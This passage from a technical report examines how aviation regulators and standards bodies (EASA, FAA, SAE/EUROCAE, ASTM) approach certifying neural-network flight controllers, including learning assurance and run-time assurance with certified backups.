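A learned controller is just as vulnerable to bad assumptions about sensors and pilots, and it also breaks the chain of evidence that DO-178C relies on. For example, replacing the F-16 benchmark's elevator rule with a network of 13,000 weights would break that chain.

**Requirements.** A learned controller must still meet the top-level requirement to reach 5 g without overshooting. Engineers would normally derive more detailed requirements from it and check each one against the requirement above it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) observes that with a learned implementation "those links are broken". The only detailed description of the controller is its list of weights, and no one can check whether a particular weight follows from the need to reach 5 g.

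The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace. A reviewer can confirm that it computes the network's output correctly without learning why the network commands 12 degrees of elevator in a given dive.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage of a neural network, since every input passes through all the neurons. That test exercises only one of the possible combinations of "on" and "off" neurons, so full coverage no longer suggests that unintended behavior is absent.

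A learned controller's behavior depends on its training examples, which DO-178C does not treat as part of the design. If the training dives include no inverted aircraft, nothing specifies what the network does when the aircraft is inverted. Test cases drawn from the same collection have the same gap, so the network can pass them all without being tested on an inverted aircraft.

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small flight computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle differences, so the manufacturer has to show that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one it tested.

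Neural networks also complicate failure analysis. An engineer can ask what happens if a sensor sticks or a wire breaks, but the FAA notes that a network's abnormal behavior may not be identifiable in advance. The manufacturer may therefore not know which failures to classify.

Ordinary methods still cover the hardware, the code that runs the network and the system around it, which narrows the problem. In some cases, a proof could also supply the missing requirement. For the point-mass pull-up, for example, the network must command at least 5 g near the edge of the invariant set. Engineers can trace such a requirement up to the safety claim, but researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks and simplified motion.

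### EASA's learning assurance

EASA extends the certification evidence to cover the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and testing it, which makes a W.

For a learned recovery controller, the manufacturer would first define the operational design domain, which is the range of speeds, dive angles, bank angles and weights in which the controller may act. It would then show that the training data cover this domain, measure performance on separate data, and quantify how well the results should carry over to new cases. Finally, it would freeze the network, convert it, and show that the conversion did not make it worse.

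The numerical bound is the weakest part for a rare and fatal event. A million independent test dives without a failure give a bound of about three failures per million dives, which applies only to dives drawn in the same way as the tests. The domain is also hard to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining it because developers have had no further guidance. For a fighter recovery, someone would have to decide whether the domain includes an inverted aircraft with a damaged wing.

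EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the public had three months to comment, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The rules were still a proposal in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving toward the requirements for particular areas.

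The proposal classifies AI by the role left to people. According to EASA (2026), Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with limited or no human intervention in real time. Avionics and Testing Innovations describes the proposal as covering Levels 1 and 2. The proposal includes supervised learning, in which a network imitates labeled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. A learned version of Auto GCAS would probably belong to Level 3, because it has to act when the pilot is unconscious.

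These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's stated policy is to begin without learned components at level A or B. This policy excludes any learned function whose failure could destroy an airliner.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Concept papers are non-binding guidance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the draft would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that makes flying safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. If that is right, EASA would be moving toward the military practice of counting lives saved. But a learned recovery system whose false activation could be catastrophic would not qualify for the reduction.

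### ARP6983 and ED-324

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It uses the same W-shaped process and is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

The standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

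The first edition of the standard will go no higher than level C and will cover only supervised learning, with a network that does not change after training. Many learned flight controllers, including those for the simulated F-16, are trained with reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report by mid-2027 on how the standard would have to change for reinforcement learning, which the committee intends to cover in a second edition.

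Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about the draft standard's schedule, because it needs the standard for its own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants manufacturers to measure properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to check whether the data cover all valid inputs.

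For ordinary software, regulators rely on process evidence because the finished product is too complicated to test exhaustively. The FAA's objection is reasonable for networks, since a careful process gives less assurance when engineers cannot inspect the result. But a finished network is also too complicated to test exhaustively. At level A, a manufacturer would probably need process evidence, measurements of the finished network, and proofs about its most dangerous behavior.

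### The FAA roadmap and ASTM F3269

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Version I of its roadmap, from July 2024, still appears to be current. It separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which it leaves mostly to research. It sets no maximum assurance level but recommends starting with low-risk functions. In 2024 the FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

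An early documented case is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower calculation. The function is at assurance level D because the pilot always decides. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on what evidence would be acceptable, including a description of the data, the training and the conditions for use. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, stress that the network was not held to a lower assurance standard for being a small part of a larger system.

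Learned controllers may be certified first on small drones. The FAA accepts more risk for small drones than for airliners, and its roadmap suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone even for a system that could cause a loss of control. The same system on an airliner would need level A.

ASTM International, another standards body, takes a different approach in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard leaves the learned controller unassured and surrounds it with assured parts: a monitor, a switch, a recovery function and an "input manager" that checks sensor data before the other parts use it. Its examples include a ground collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

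F3269-21 is the only one of these documents that a manufacturer can already use as a finished standard. Its committee wrote it with drones in mind but allows its use on crewed aircraft. It sets no limit on criticality, because the safety assessment determines the level the assured parts must reach. The authority must still accept this approach for a particular aircraft.

| Body | Document | Status in late 2026 | Criticality | Learning covered |
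|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | still a proposal in September | initial policy excludes levels A and B | supervised and unsupervised |
| EUROCAE and SAE | ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft, due December 31 | up to level C | supervised, fixed after training |
| FAA | AI roadmap, Version I | published 2024, not a rule | no set ceiling, starting with low levels | fixed after training first |
| ASTM | F3269-21 | active since 2021 | any, carried by the monitor and backup | any, because the learned part is unassured |

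None of these routes currently allows a learned controller to fly an airliner without a backup of the highest assurance level.

### "What cannot be verified cannot be certified"

EASA's exclusion of levels A and B comes close to this view. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the SAE and EUROCAE committee also set out to explain why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The argument assumes that certification requires verification and that nobody can verify a learned controller.

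Whether certification requires verification depends on what "verification" means. If verifying a controller means showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours, then nobody has verified any flight software, and requiring verification would ground every modern airliner. If it means completing an accepted set of checks, then certification does require it, but regulators can change which checks they accept. They did so when they accepted DO-333, which lets proofs replace some tests.

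Nobody can yet verify a large learned controller to the confidence that level A requires. Network verifiers can, however, prove properties of small networks for every input, which testing cannot do for most conventional programs. The agreement between Collins and the FAA also shows that a regulator can accept a network when the consequences of an error are minor. That network only recommends an altitude, which the pilot is free to ignore, so its acceptance is weak evidence about a controller that moves the elevator. This justifies limiting how critical a learned component's function can be, but not banning learned components.

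The FAA's roadmap calls for treating AI as an algorithm and keeping the designer responsible, because an AI system's malfunctions differ from a person's. It rejects the common comparison with human pilots, whom authorities license after a limited examination even though nobody can verify them either. An examiner who sees a pilot recover from ten unusual attitudes can infer a lot about the eleventh, because people tend to generalize in familiar ways. Ten successes reveal less about a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, performed well in most encounters but turned into an intruder's path in a few.

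The argument is therefore right about current practice at levels A and B, but it does not show that certification is impossible in principle. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) takes a similar position and recommends new AI-specific standards and further research instead of exclusion. Certification also does not guarantee safety. MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes even though regulators had certified it and its software met its specification.

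### "A certified backup makes the learned controller's correctness irrelevant"

Collins Aerospace gave a version of this view in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). According to the company's slides, the learned component may still contain surprises, but the architecture ensures that they do not affect the system's safety. The Simplex argument supports this claim if the monitor, the switch and the backup all work. The remaining questions are whether a certified system can meet those conditions and whether safety is then independent of the learned controller.

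**The backup must cover every state in which the learned controller may fly.** In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revised standard, require both a working monitor and a working recovery at each operating point. Where either is missing, the designer has to develop it or prohibit operation there. For a fighter, this means computing or simulating the recoverable set, which is difficult for a realistic aircraft.

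**The monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level that the learned controller would have needed.** Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that if the learned function is level A, those parts must be too. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a manufacturer would not use the backup as the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. For ground collision avoidance, the answer is easy, because a backup that only rolls the aircraft and pulls up at 5 g cannot fly a mission. For an autopilot whose backup is a simpler autopilot, the manufacturer has to show that the learned version is worth the added complexity.

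**The monitor must not cause accidents itself.** MCAS, though not a run-time assurance system, could also act against the pilots because of a sensor reading. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor jumped from about 36 to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the other stayed near 15. The jump amounts to about 50 degrees per second, far faster than an airliner's angle of attack changes in a normal climb. ASTM's input manager is designed to reject such data by comparing them with known models of behavior. It would have more trouble with a steady error, as in the Lion Air crash of October 2018, where the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees. Comparing them would show that one was wrong but not which. Switching the protection off is then the safest choice only if the aircraft can fly without it.

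**The learned controller determines how often the backup is needed.** The crash rate is the number of takeovers per hour multiplied by the chance that a takeover fails. A backup that fails once in 10,000 takeovers meets the civil limit of 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour if it takes over once in 100,000 hours. If it takes over every ten hours, the crash rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the limit. To meet the limit at that rate, the backup could fail no more than once in 100 million takeovers.

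A proof that the backup cannot fail applies only to the model, so the number of takeovers still matters. In a real aircraft, each takeover is another chance for a sensor error, a gust beyond the assumed limit or a difference between the model and the aircraft to cause a failure. The learned controller also influences which states the backup starts from. If that controller tends to approach the ground at high speed and in a steep bank, a failure rate measured over random dives no longer applies.

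Advocates of run-time assurance mostly make a narrower claim. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the method keeps the operation safe by limiting a complex flight controller, and caution that people can easily mistake it for a way to certify that controller. They also cite earlier work in which a designer gets partial credit for any assurance the complex function already has.

The number of takeovers also limits the freedom to update the learned controller after certification, which is one of the method's main attractions. An update can make takeovers more frequent even if the backup is unchanged. The manufacturer could check this by counting takeovers in service or in realistic simulation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that they happen less than once in 100,000 hours would require about 300,000 hours without one. A fleet the size of Autoland's would reach that total after 120 hours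 per aircraft.
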